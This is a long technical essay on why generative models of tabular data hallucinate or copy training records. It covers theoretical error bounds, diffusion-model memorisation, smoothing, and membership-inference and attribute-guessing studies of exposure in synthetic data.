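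Kalai and Vempala's model world doesn't allow for the answer "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues added it in 2025, along with prompts. In their version, each prompt has one correct answer, chosen at random from a list, but the training data sometimes contain "I don't know" instead. In a table, the prompt could be "female pilot over 65", the answer her diagnosis, and "I don't know" a blank in the diagnosis column.

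Kalai and colleagues define the singleton rate as the number of prompts that the training data answer exactly once, divided by the number of training examples N. With 99% probability,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − calibration gap,

where E is the smallest number of wrong answers that any prompt has. The calibration gap compares how often the model's output and the real data contain responses to which the model gives a probability above 1/E. It is a weaker requirement than full calibration because it concerns a single threshold.

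The proof turns generation into a yes-or-no test of whether a response is valid, where the answer is "yes" if the model gives the response a high enough probability. A well-calibrated generator's error rate is at least about twice the test's. For prompts that the training data never answer, the model's output can't depend on the correct answers, so the supplement to the 2026 article treats those answers as if they were drawn after training. The test is then wrong half the time on average on these prompts, which adds half the missing mass to its error rate. The generator's error rate is therefore at least about the missing mass.

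Including "I don't know" in the training data therefore doesn't solve the problem. A calibrated model leaves answers blank about as often as they are blank in the data and guesses the rest. A model that leaves the answer blank whenever it is unsure avoids these errors, but its output has more blanks than the data. Kalai and colleagues stress that such a model need not hallucinate. One that answers from a database and otherwise says "I don't know" would never hallucinate, though it would imitate its training data poorly.

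This bound doesn't suit most tables. A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the term 2/E subtracts only half a percentage point. The patient file has three possible diagnoses and so only two wrong answers, which makes this term 100% and the bound useless. The term for sample size exceeds 100% with 1,000 records and falls to about 1.5% only with 100 million. A random guess among three equally likely diagnoses is still wrong two times in three, but it is right far more often than a model's guess at a birthday, which is almost never right.

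### Giving up calibration, and running out of memory

Calibrated models must hallucinate, and Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that dropping calibration doesn't let a model invent only true statements about arbitrary facts. They define innovation as the total probability that a model gives to statements absent from its training data. For records, this is the share of invented combinations in the output.

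They assume that at most K statements are true and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. If there are U unseen statements, each has at most a K/U chance of being true. It follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

hallucination rate ≥ innovation × (1 − K/(δU)).

With 1,000 true statements and a million unseen ones, at least 98% of what the model invents is false, with 95% confidence. The formula doesn't include calibration or the size of the training data. The model can avoid false statements only by inventing nothing, because any single unseen statement is almost certainly false, and probability spread over many of them falls almost entirely on false ones.

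Das and Srivastava repeated the experiment with seven-attribute biographies and simple models that use only the last few values. Every invented biography was false. In a less artificial test, they trained similar models on 2,350 customer reviews and asked people and language models whether the output could be a review. The share of output judged not to be a possible review closely followed the share that was new.

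A model may produce false output even if its training file contains every fact, because it has limited room to store them. In *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, Guo and Li (2026) consider a closed world in which the model has seen all the true statements and everything else is false, so it only has to recognise which statements it has seen. If it must accept every true statement and may wrongly accept a share ε of the false ones, it needs about log₂(1/ε) bits of memory for each true statement, provided that true statements are very rare. The memory needed to eliminate errors completely keeps growing as the number of false statements grows.

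The Korean survey has about 750 unoccupied cells for every occupied one. If the occupied cells were arbitrary, a model with 5 bits per occupied cell would have to accept one in 32 of the unoccupied cells, or about 23 false combinations for every true one. With 10 bits per occupied cell, it would accept fewer than one false combination for every true one. Guo and Li also show that a model with too little memory minimises the usual training loss by assigning high confidence to all the facts and equally high confidence to some falsehoods. Losing some facts, or lowering confidence in everything, would give a higher loss for the same memory. They found this pattern in small models trained on random strings and in larger ones tuned on real book numbers (ISBNs).

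### Do attribute combinations behave like arbitrary facts?

All these lower bounds on false output rely on unseen statements being indistinguishable from one another, which attribute combinations often aren't. Suppose a population has 100 equally common occupations and 100 equally common districts, occupation is independent of district, and all 10,000 combinations exist. In a sample of 1,000 people, about 905 would have a combination that appears only once, so Good's estimator would correctly put the missing mass at about 90%. If a model had learned that the two attributes are independent, about 90% of its rows would contain combinations absent from the sample, but all of them would exist in the population. The bounds on false output don't apply here because there are no false combinations.

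Sparsity often holds, because real tables have many more empty cells than occupied ones, but regularity is a problem. Kalai and Vempala allow some cells to be more plausible than others, as long as no unseen combination is more than r times as likely to be real as the average one, with a similar limit on expected probabilities. The sparsity term in their bound then grows to 3re^(−s)/δ. In the Korean sample, at 95% confidence, this term is as large as the entire missing mass once r reaches about 5.5. Since the average unseen cell has about a 1 in 860 chance of being real, the theorem guarantees nothing if even one unseen combination has more than about a 0.6% chance. A traveller who differs from dozens of people in the sample only by being one income band higher surely has a much better chance than that.

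The biographies in the experiments satisfy the assumptions because Miao and Kearns drew 10,000 people's attributes from lists and counted any other combination as false. If a model gives one of these people the wrong college, it makes a false claim about a named person. Without the name, the same row describes a possible graduate. Synthetic records usually have no names and make no claim about a particular person, so a new combination of college, subject and job is normally the harmless kind of invented combination.

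The bound comes closer to applying if a "real" combination is one that someone alive today has. In a table with 60 detailed attributes, hardly any invented row will match a living person, whatever rules the model has learned, because chance decides which of the many possible combinations belong to someone. If "real" only means possible, there is no such lower limit on errors. Kalai and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish one-off details, which lead to unavoidable errors, from recurring regularities such as grammar, which don't.

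But a learnable rule helps only if the model learns it. The rule that nobody under fifteen is a pilot is easy to learn from a large file, yet a model that generates occupation independently of age will still output pilots under fifteen. Networks can make the same kind of mistake when they interpolate between clusters of records. The share of impossible records can therefore be larger or smaller than the missing mass. If the training data contain no errors, every impossible record is invented, so the share of impossible records cannot exceed the share of invented ones. Under Das and Srivastava's assumptions the two shares are nearly equal, but in an ordinary table many invented records may be possible.

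Most tables contain both rules and arbitrary details. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026) study such a mixture in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, where an unseen statement can be true because it follows from a rule. They divide the information that a model keeps about its training data into three parts: the rules, the facts that no rule explains, and which examples were in the data. If the total is limited, keeping more of one part leaves less room for the others. Information about which examples were in the data does not help a model recognise true statements, and in a file of patients it could reveal whose records were included.

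Xu and colleagues trained small language models on facts about relationships between entities. Some facts were arbitrary, and others followed from rules, such as the rule that a father's mother is a grandmother. When the number of rules rose from 16 to 6,400 and the number of training facts of each kind stayed fixed, models of the same size accepted more false statements about the arbitrary facts. Larger models accepted fewer. If the same holds for tables, a generator that is too small may learn which ages and occupations go together but have less capacity left to remember which unusual combinations are real.

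## Why a combination held by one record reappears

A generator with plenty of capacity may copy unusual combinations, because a model that only repeats its training records gets the best possible score on the usual training objective. A generator with too little capacity does not retain these combinations.

### The best fit to the training records

Most generators learn by maximum likelihood or an approximation to it. Training adjusts the model's probabilities q to make the training records as probable as possible. For n records, the score is the average log-probability

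L(q) = (1/n) Σ log q(xᵢ).

If p̂ stands for each combination's share of the training records, this is the same as

L(q) = −H(p̂) − KL(p̂ ‖ q).

H(p̂), the entropy of the file, measures how varied the records are and doesn't depend on the model. KL(p̂ ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the shares in the file. It is zero if they agree everywhere and positive otherwise. Only the distribution that puts probability 1/n on each record and zero elsewhere gets the best score. For the ten patients, that means 30% for healthy female clerks, 10% for each singleton and zero for the 48 empty cells, which is what a resampler produces. Generative adversarial networks would ideally reach the same distribution, since a perfect discriminator can tell real rows from artificial ones unless the generator's distribution matches the training file.

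A single record can have a strong effect on the score. In the hospital file of 10,000 patients, suppose a model gives the female pilot over 65 with diabetes a probability of one in a million. Raising it to one in 10,000 shrinks every other probability by about 0.01%. Her log-probability rises by 4.6, and those of the other 9,999 patients fall by about 1.0 in total, so the score improves. This happens even if the true frequency of her combination is one in a million, although the model then predicts new patients less well.

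### How a diffusion model arrives at a training record

Diffusion models reach the same endpoint less directly. During training, the network receives a record with random noise added and estimates the original. Under the usual squared error, the best estimate is the average of all the originals that could have produced the noisy version, weighted by how likely each is. But the only originals in training are the n records themselves. If z is the noisy version and σ the amount of noise, record i gets the weight

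wᵢ = exp(−‖z − xᵢ‖²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖z − xⱼ‖²/2σ²).

At each step, these models get their direction from the "score", which is the weighted average minus z, all divided by σ². *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025) describes the score as every training record pulling the noisy point towards itself, with a strength that depends on the distance between them.

Suppose there are only two records, at 0 and 1 on a line, and the noisy point is at 0.4.

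| Noise σ | Weight of the record at 0 | Weight of the record at 1 | Best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52% | 48% | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 75% | 25% | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.005% | 0.00005 |

The estimate is a blend of both records when there is a lot of noise, but it becomes practically identical to the nearer one as the noise decreases. Generation starts with heavy noise and reduces it to zero, so at some point one record dominates the estimate and the output converges to that record. How early this happens depends on how far away the other records are. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2023) concludes that a model with the exact optimal score can only replicate its training data.

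*Understanding and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models for Tabular Data* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies this argument to TabSyn. This generator encodes each row as a list of numbers with a variational autoencoder, runs diffusion on those numbers and decodes the result. With the exact optimal score and infinitely small steps, diffusion would generate the encoding of a training record.

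Real models learn the function imperfectly and take steps of finite size. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Memory and Overfitting Phenomena in Stochastic Interpolation Models*, Li, Lin and Yu (2026) calculate the effect of this for a broad family of models that includes many diffusion models. With the exact function but a finite step size h, their bound on the distance from the output to the nearest training record shrinks roughly in proportion to √h. An imperfectly learned function adds a term that grows with the square root of the training error, and random sampling adds some Gaussian noise. Each output is therefore a training record plus three kinds of deviation. If the steps are small and the training error is low, the output has to stay close to the training set, so a very good fit can be a warning sign of copying.

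Decoding to the nearest category removes small deviations in a column of categories, but they remain visible in a column of numbers. One record in a census dataset describes a divorced, white American woman of 47 who works in sales for 45 hours a week. Fang and colleagues found an output from TabSyn with the same values in 13 of the 15 columns. The age was 48 instead of 47, and the census weight, a number used to scale the survey up to the population, was 207,915 instead of 207,207. A search for exact matches would classify this output as an invented combination.

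### What stops real models short of copying everything

If a model that optimised its training objective perfectly would only copy its training data, anything new in its output comes from optimising that objective imperfectly. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* attributes any creativity in diffusion models to this failure.

One reason for the failure is limited capacity. The optimal function has to fit every record individually, so representing it takes more parameters as the file grows, while the number needed to represent a simple population stays the same. *Provable Separations between Memorization and Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2025) links copying to both the statistical properties of the training objective and the capacity of the network. In *Denoising Score Matching with Random Features* (2025), a simple network copied nothing once the training samples outnumbered its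 adjustable features. With fewer samples than features, copying also increased with the number of noisy versions of each sample used in training. Experiments with ordinary networks on small images were consistent with these results.

*Taking a Big Step* (2025) shows that large learning rates, meaning large adjustments to the weights at each training step, can prevent copying. When there is little noise, the optimal function changes so abruptly between records that training with large steps cannot settle on it.

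Training may also end before the model copies much. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) used artificial data generated by known rules, so it was possible to check whether new outputs were valid. The models first learned the rules and produced valid outputs that were not in the training set, and only later began to reproduce training examples.

Stopping training between the two phases would give valid and mostly new outputs, but the usual signal for when to stop, a rise in the loss on held-out data, doesn't work. In the image models of *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026), that loss kept falling throughout training, even as the models began to copy. The curvature of the loss, which measures how sharply it bends around an input, was a better signal. Its average on held-out images fell to a minimum and then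 rose once the model began to copy heavily.

TabSyn's decoder is a further obstacle to exact copying. Fang and colleagues point out that even if diffusion returns the exact encoding of a training record, randomness in the decoder may turn it into a slightly different row.

### Completing a row from a single donor

Generators that fill in a row one attribute at a time, such as decision trees, Bayesian networks and language models, can copy a person without any of this machinery. Suppose a model of the ten patients uses all the earlier columns to choose the next value, and has so far generated "F, 65+". Two patients match, one with no occupation and one pilot. If the model picks "pilot", only one patient is left to supply the diagnosis:

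p(diabetes | F, 65+, pilot) = 1/1 = 100%.

Her record is the only donor, the one from which the model takes the remaining values. The values "65+, pilot" are enough to single her out. With 60 columns instead of four, the first four values might match only one person, and the other 56 would then all come from that person's record. Anyone who can prompt a language model trained on such records could supply the first few attributes and let the model complete the rest.

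Smoothing weakens the donor's influence by adding a small number α to every count before calculating the probabilities. With k possible values, the formula is

p(value | earlier columns) = (count of the value + α) / (number of donors + αk).

For the pilot's diagnosis, k is 3.

| α | Diabetes | Asthma | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 85% | 8% | 8% |
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 25% |

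With α = 1 in all four columns, the probability of her full combination is

6/12 × 3/8 × 2/5 × 2/4 = 3.75%,

compared with 10% without smoothing. Fitting the model again without her record gives

5/11 × 2/7 × 1/4 × 1/3 ≈ 1.1%.

With smoothing, her record makes the combination about three and a half times as likely, whereas without smoothing the combination could appear only if her record was in the file.

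Smoothing reduces copying but doesn't necessarily hide the patient's diagnosis. Among 1,000 artificial rows, about 75 would be female pilots over 65, of whom 37 or 38 would have diabetes and about 19 each would have asthma or no diagnosis. Someone who knows that the hospital had one such patient can still guess that she had diabetes, because it is the most common value in those rows. Smoothing also creates implausible people, and with α = 1, one in five artificial boys under fifteen would be a pilot.

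Decision trees usually limit the problem with a minimum leaf size, the smallest number of training records that a group may contain, but this helps only if the records in a group have different values. If the minimum is two, a tree for diagnosis can no longer isolate the pilot, but it can group her with the other woman over 65. Both have diabetes, so the model still gives diabetes to every artificial woman in that group.

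If each group must have at least five patients, the tree can split the ten patients only once, and the best split is by sex. Two of the five women have diabetes, so an artificial female pilot over 65 has a 40% chance of having it. An artificial female clerk of working age has the same chance, although none of the three in the file has diabetes. In a file this small, avoiding small groups means ignoring most of the differences between patients. A large file has more donors for each group, but detailed columns quickly reduce their number.

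### When fitting singletons makes a model more accurate

In *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, Feldman argues that making a model ignore singletons, one possible response to these risks, can reduce its accuracy. The argument concerns classifiers, which predict one attribute, the label, from the others. In a patient file, the label could be the diagnosis.

Feldman assumes that the population consists of many subpopulations, some common and many rare, and that the learner doesn't know in advance how common each one is. Feldman also assumes that, for a substantial share of subpopulations, the learner cannot predict the label well until it has seen an example.

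Suppose a subpopulation appears once in a file of n records. Its true frequency may be around 1/n, in which case more of its members will turn up later and memorizing the label will help to classify them. Or the record may be an outlier from a subpopulation so rare that no other member will ever appear, in which case memorizing its label has almost no benefit but doesn't reduce the classifier's accuracy. One example isn't enough to determine which case applies, so the most accurate strategy is to memorize the label in both.

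The cost of not doing so is

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (number of singletons with the wrong prediction).

Here τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appears exactly once in the file. If α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation,

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)].

Good's method estimates this quantity from singletons and pairs. In the earlier file of 1,000 people, with 200 singletons and 60 pairs, the estimate was 0.6 per 1,000. If those were the counts of subpopulations, a classifier that got all 200 singletons wrong would misclassify at least 12% more of the population than the best possible classifier.

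Feldman gives an example with 50,000 subpopulations, where the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third is one-third as frequent as the first, and so on. In a sample of n = 50,000, about 17% of the examples are the only one from their subpopulation, and each of these that the classifier fails to fit adds about 0.47/n to its error. With ten possible labels, a classifier that doesn't memorise would be wrong about 7 percentage points more often than the best one, whose error is about 15%.

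The result depends on that long tail. If hardly any of the population belongs to subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n, τ₁ is tiny and ignoring singletons adds almost no error. When labels may be wrong, the classifier should still fit a singleton's recorded label as long as that label is more likely than any other to be correct, although failing to fit it adds less error than it would if labels were always right.

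Some evidence comes from differentially private training, which limits how much any one record can change the model. Feldman cites image classifiers whose accuracy fell from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on house numbers when they were trained this way. The images that such classifiers get wrong and ordinary ones get right are mostly outliers or atypical examples. In later experiments, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found that removing memorised examples from the training data noticeably reduced accuracy.

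The argument needs care when applied to synthetic records. A classifier receives a patient's other attributes and predicts only the label, so it can memorize her diagnosis without ever generating her record. A generator outputs whole combinations, and an accurate one produces those held by a single training record less often than they appear in the file, so accuracy is no reason to copy them at their full rate. The generator may not need to memorize a record if it can infer from general patterns how common the combination is. The theory also counts only errors averaged over the population, so it leaves out the harm that a copied diagnosis does to one patient.

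Still, memorisation may extend beyond labels. Feldman mentions later work showing that, for some natural data distributions, a model must memorise information about entire training examples to come close to the best possible accuracy.

### Training length and table size

Fang and colleagues tested how copying in tabular diffusion models depends on training. They used four public datasets: American census records (Adult), Taiwanese credit-card clients (Default), visits to online shops (Shoppers) and particle measurements from a telescope (Magic). They counted an output as memorised if the distance to its nearest training record was less than a third of the distance to the second nearest.

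The share of memorised outputs generally rose during training and then levelled off. TabSyn's share stabilised after roughly 500 epochs (passes through the training data), while that of TabDDPM, which applies diffusion directly to the columns, kept fluctuating for up to 4,000 epochs. Yet both models ended up with similar shares on each dataset.

| Dataset | Training records | Memorised, TabSyn | Memorised, TabDDPM |
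|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 28,943 | 29% | 31% |
| Default | 24,000 | 20% | 19% |
| Shoppers | 9,864 | 28% | 31% |
| Magic | 15,215 | 80% | 78% |

These shares probably overstate copying. In a separate test, Fang and colleagues trained the models on half of the data and checked whether the outputs were closer to that half or to the other. For TabSyn on the Magic data, about 50.5% were closer to the training half. If 80% of the outputs had been near-copies, and the rest had been equally likely to be closer to either half, the figure should have been around 90%. The one-third rule also labelled an artificial 50-year-old man who works 60 hours a week as memorised, although the nearest real man was 67 and worked 40 hours.

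The rise during training is ambiguous for a similar reason. A barely trained model may produce rows that are far from every real record, so the nearest and second-nearest records are about equally distant. As the outputs become more realistic, more of them will pass the one-third test even if the model copies nothing. Retraining without particular records would separate copying from greater realism, but the experiment didn't include that.

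Fang and colleagues trained TabSyn on random samples of 0.1%, 1%, 10%, 50% and 100% of four training sets. Memorisation was highest at 0.1% in all four. It had already increased noticeably at 10% for the shopping data, while for the telescope data the increase became prominent only at 0.1%.

The direction of the results fits the theory, but 0.1% of these training sets is only about 10 to 29 records. A neural network can easily store that many, so the strongest results provide little evidence about models trained on a hospital file with thousands of patients. The differences between datasets at 10% suggest that the number of records alone doesn't determine when copying begins.

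### From copying to generalising

Research on images, where there is more evidence, shows that the change can be abrupt. *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models* (2026) trained networks of two sizes on simulated maps of the universe. When the training set grew from 512 to 1,024 images, the share of new outputs rose from 34% to 100% for the smaller network and from 17% to 84% for the larger one. But both networks had a fixed amount of training, so they went through the smaller sets many more times, and the training-set size at which the jump occurred partly reflects that choice.

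The effects of training time and dataset size on copying are hard to separate in general. *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization* (2026) cites theory predicting that the time until a model starts copying grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. If so, a model trained on a hundred times as many records would take a hundred times as long to start copying, and the paper conjectures that most practical image models would finish training before copying starts. Its experiments needed a fairly small dataset because conditions that produced both good images and eventual copying were difficult to find. Many tables are small enough that a model trained on them for a long time might well start copying.

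There may be an intermediate stage between copying and generalising. In *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, Pham (2026) trained image models on increasingly large datasets and found that "spurious" outputs became more common around the transition and then rarer again. These outputs do not closely resemble any training image, yet the model produces them repeatedly. The equivalent in a table would be an invented combination that recurs, which a search for copies would miss. With larger networks, the whole transition occurred at larger dataset sizes.

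One way to recognise generalisation is to compare models trained on different data. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained two models on separate sets of face photographs and gave both the same random starting noise. When the sets were small, each model produced one of its own training images. When the sets were large, both produced almost the same new face, even though they had no training image in common. *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models* (Maillard and Goldt, 2026) sets out to explain this result.

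*Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training* (2026) describes this in terms of how much information an output carries about which dataset the model was trained on, which is little when the model generalises and a lot when it copies. This is close to the causal definition of copying, except that the whole dataset is swapped instead of one record being removed. But even if swapping datasets leaves the outputs nearly identical overall, a few individual records could still have a large effect.

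Maillard and Goldt solved a simple case exactly. Their generator is linear: it estimates how strongly the columns vary together and draws new rows with the same pattern. They measure copying by the cosine similarity between an output and the most similar training record, which is 1 if they point in exactly the same direction. If there are far more columns than records, it is about

√(2 ln n / (n(1 + s²))),

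where s² is the amount of regularisation, which smooths the estimate. Without regularisation, the similarity is about 0.30 for 100 records and 0.12 for 1,000. Copying therefore fades early, well before the number of records reaches the number of columns. Models trained on separate data begin to agree only when the two numbers are comparable.

Even then, both models may miss the most important pattern, such as a hidden factor like wealth that affects many columns at once. A model starts to recover such a factor only when the number of records per column exceeds 1/β², where β is the strength of the factor relative to the noise. A strong factor with β = 4 requires more than one record for every 16 columns, but a weak one with β = 0.5 requires more than four records per column. A generator could therefore stop copying, and agree with another trained on different people, without having learned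 how wealth affects the columns. Maillard and Goldt found that diffusion models of real images can also agree without having learned the main factors, so this isn't limited to the linear case.

*An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) traces the transition to how easily the model can identify the training example behind a noisy input. When this is easy, one example dominates, as in the last row of the table with two records. It becomes harder with more noise, with limits on how much of the input the model can use, and with more training examples, which add candidates. All three changes push the model from copying towards generalising.

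That balance can differ within a single model. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that a model trained on a finite dataset often produces a mixture of copied and new images, depending on how densely the training examples cover each region of the data. A model can therefore copy some patients' records even when the file is large enough for it to generalise about most patients.

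## Whether rare records are copied more than common ones

Models seem most likely to copy unusual records. Few other training records resemble them, so a model has few other examples to draw on when it generates something similar. Experiments on synthetic tables appear to confirm this, but some diffusion models reproduce typical training examples first.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different quantities. Retention is whether the trained model has stored a record closely enough to reconstruct it from a noisy or partial version. Output is how often the model produces the record in normal use. Exposure is how much the output reveals about the person behind the record, including the fact that the person was in the training data. Researchers use "memorisation" for all three, but copying, as defined earlier, concerns output.

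### Equal copying, unequal exposure

Suppose a model trained on the records of 10,000 patients outputs a randomly chosen training record one time in ten. The rest of the time, it draws from general patterns that hardly depend on any one patient. One patient has a combination that 99 others share and that the general patterns produce once in 100 rows. Another patient is the only one with her combination, which the general patterns would produce once in ten million rows. The table shows how many of 10,000 artificial rows should have each combination.

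| Combination | Patient in the training data | Patient not in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 100 | 99.9 |
| Singleton | 0.1 | 0.001 |

Each patient's record adds, on average, a tenth of a row with the same combination to a release. Nobody could notice this for the common combination, because the number of such rows already varies by about ten between releases. For the singleton, the patient's record makes the combination about 110 times as likely to appear. Nine releases in ten won't contain it, but if one does, that is strong evidence that she was in the file.

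A memorisation measure based on ratios can be higher for rare records even if the model copies all records equally often. The common combination appears 1,000 times as often as the singleton, but the number of rows that depend on one person's record is the same for both. The ratio between the two columns is much higher for the singleton, so Van den Burg and Williams's memorisation score, the logarithm of that ratio, is about 4.7 for that patient and 0.001 for the other.

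### Exposure in synthetic tables

Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2022), in *Synthetic Data – Anonymisation Groundhog Day*, measured exposure by simulating many releases. For each person they studied, some of the simulated training sets of 1,000 records included that person and others had a random substitute. They trained generators on these sets, then used a classifier to predict from the artificial rows whether the person had been in the training data, a task called membership inference. Their "privacy gain" score is 1 if the classifier does no better than guessing and 0 if it is always right.

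The study used the Adult census records and a Texas dataset with attributes such as illness severity and total charges. From each dataset, it tested five people chosen at random and five outliers, who had a rare category or an extreme number in some column. The random people had a gain close to 1. In the Texas data, under one version of the test, four of the five outliers had a gain below 0.8 with all three generators. One had a gain below 0.005 with CTGAN, which means the classifier was almost always right about that person.

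It was hard to predict which outliers would be most exposed. Under the same version of the test, three of the Texas outliers had a gain below 0.3 with CTGAN but up to 0.77 with IndHist, a much simpler generator. In the census data, the lowest gain with IndHist was 0.64 under one version of the test. Under another version, the lowest gain was below 0.32 and belonged to a different person.

IndHist draws each column independently, so it can reproduce a combination of values only by chance. It still exposed some outliers, so exposure does not prove copying.

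A single extreme value can leave a record poorly protected. Stadler and colleagues also tested two differentially private generators at a setting that should have guaranteed a privacy gain of at least 0.89, but two of the five Texas outliers had a gain below 0.1. The software had read the list of categories and the range of each numerical column from the training data, so a person with a unique category or the highest charge changed what the generator could output. After Stadler and colleagues supplied this information separately, most outliers had the guaranteed protection.

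Meeus, Guépin and colleagues (2023), in *Achilles' Heels*, compared several ways of finding the most exposed people, using four groups of ten. The first group was chosen at random, the second had a rare value in some column, and the third had the combinations of values that would be least likely if the columns were independent. The fourth group was the most isolated, with the largest average distance to their five nearest neighbours across all columns. The training sets again had 1,000 records. The scores below give the probability that the test rates a release with the person higher than a release without them, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

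| People selected | UK census, Synthpop | UK census, Bayesian network | Adult, Synthpop | Adult, Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Rare value | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Least likely values | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Most isolated | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The isolated people had the highest average in every column, though by only about 0.02 in the last one, where their scores varied a lot. A person's distance from everyone else across all attributes predicts exposure better than a single rare value does.

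But these were the ten most isolated people in the entire dataset, which for the UK census means ten out of 569,741. Most singletons have much closer neighbours. The groups were small because testing one person took 1.5 to 6 hours, so testing everyone in a training set of 1,000 could have taken 250 days.

The randomly chosen people were also at some risk. The UK census data had 17 attributes, so many of them were probably unique in a training set of 1,000. Random people may also have appeared almost perfectly protected in the earlier experiment partly because the test was weaker. Stadler and colleagues trained their classifier with ten simulated models, while Meeus and colleagues used 4,000 simulated datasets.

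Someone may already know that a person is in the data and want to learn their other attributes. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026), in *SoK*, tested fourteen methods of guessing hidden attributes against thirteen methods of producing protected data. They compared results for people in the training data with results for people from the same population who were not in it. If most female pilots over 65 have diabetes, someone could correctly guess that one of them has it without access to her record, so only a difference between the groups is evidence of memorisation.

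Most successful guesses came from general patterns. Among the synthetic data generators, only TabDDPM, the diffusion model, clearly memorised individuals, and it mainly put atypical, demographically rare people at risk. Cell suppression, which releases real records with some values removed, put the majority at the greatest risk.

Golob and colleagues' overall score also gives more weight to correct guesses of rare values. In the ten-patient file, a correct guess of diabetes, which two patients have, would count twice as much as a correct guess of asthma, which four have. This weighting makes sense if rare diagnoses are more sensitive, but it means the score is not the share of people whose attributes someone could guess.

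A record can be exposed in more than one way. Membership tests and attribute guessing ranked the generators almost identically, but they gave conflicting results for about a third of the individual records. A person whose presence in the data is easy to detect may have a diagnosis that is hard to guess, and vice versa.

### Typical examples first

A model could plausibly copy either rare or common records first. Once it handles common examples well, most of the remaining training loss comes from unusual ones, so further training should concentrate on those. But common features repeatedly push the weights in the same direction, so the model may learn all the parts of a typical example sooner.

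Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues tested these ideas in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, using data from an artificial grammar. One symbol expands into two, each of those into two more, and so on for four rounds, producing a string of 16 symbols. Every symbol has four possible expansions, so there are about 6.4 billion valid strings. To make some strings rarer than others, they gave the four expansions unequal probabilities at one level of the hierarchy, for example 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%.

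Each of the 20,000 strings in the training set occurred only once, but some were made of more common parts than others. At regular points in training, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues generated 100,000 strings and recorded which training strings had appeared for the first time. On average, strings made of common parts appeared earlier.

Coincidental matches are unlikely to explain this. Given the probabilities above, a faithful generator would have less than a 0.3% chance of producing even the most common valid string in a batch of 100,000. The models overproduced common parts as copying began, which makes accidental matches with common strings more likely, but probably not by enough to explain the result.

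The models also reproduced eight-symbol halves of training strings more often than chance would explain before they reproduced any whole strings. Halves with common expansions came first. A generator of tabular data might similarly reproduce four or five attributes of a patient's record before it reproduces all of them.

The experiment on real images used 10,000 photographs of faces from the CelebA dataset. Each photograph has labels such as "bald" or "wearing lipstick". Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues used 38 of these labels, and the correlations between them, to estimate how common each face was. The model again reproduced faces with common features earlier than faces with rarer ones. By the end of training, 29% of its output was near-copies.

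This evidence is about the order of copying, and rare examples may just be copied later. With a large enough network, more than 95% of the generated strings were copies after 4,000 passes through the training data, and the model copied rarer strings on average as training went on. A hospital that stops training early might protect its unusual patients more than its typical ones, but with long enough training the model could copy both.

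The order also depended on where in the grammar the rarity arose. If the unequal probabilities applied to the first expansion, strings with common expansions did not appear earlier. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues suggest this is because diffusion models learn each level from its correlations with neighbouring parts, and the top symbol has no neighbours, but they leave the explanation open. Datasets with more rare expansions took longer to copy overall, especially when the rarity arose near the top.

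"Rare" has a different meaning here than in the table experiments. Even the rarest string follows the same grammar as the others and is built from parts that occur many times in the training set. In the census data, by contrast, the people with the highest exposure were those least like anyone else.

### Stored but seldom generated

López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026), in *From Modes to Memories*, measured retention and output separately in diffusion models of images. To measure retention, they fixed the noise level σ, gave the model a clean training image and repeatedly fed its estimate of the original back in. The estimates stay close to the image when σ is low but drift towards a blend of many images when σ is high. Their measure is the critical noise scale, σ꜀, the highest σ at which the estimates stay close.

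The earlier example had two records, at 0 and 1 on a line. For a model with the exact optimal function, σ꜀ is 0.5 here, half the distance between the records. When σ = 0.3, repeated estimates starting from 0 settle at about 0.004, so the model still distinguishes that record from its neighbour. When σ = 1, the first estimate is 0.38 and later ones approach 0.5, halfway between the records.

Now suppose the record accounts for only a small share θ of the training rows, and all the others are at a distance d. At the record's own position, its weight in the average is proportional to θ, and the weight of the other rows is roughly proportional to exp(−d²/2σ²). The estimate stays near the record as long as the first weight is larger. The two are equal when θ = exp(−d²/2σ²), and solving for σ gives

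σ꜀ ≈ d/√(2 log(1/θ)).

For a training set of 10,000 rows, the formula gives these values.

| Copies of the record | Distance to the other rows | Share of the rows | Critical noise scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d | 0.01% | 0.233d |
| 2 | d | 0.02% | 0.242d |
| 32 | d | 0.32% | 0.295d |
| 1 | 2d | 0.01% | 0.466d |

Doubling the distance doubles σ꜀, while a second copy raises it by only 4%. Output, however, depends on the number of copies. A resampler would produce a record with 32 copies 32 times as often as a record with one, regardless of their distance from other records. So an isolated record with one copy can score high on retention and low on output.

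The formula describes how σ꜀ changes but does not give its exact value, which in this two-position case is about 17% lower than the formula gives for a single copy among 10,000 rows. The values for trained networks are lower still, so López Amado and colleagues tested whether the same relationships hold in practice.

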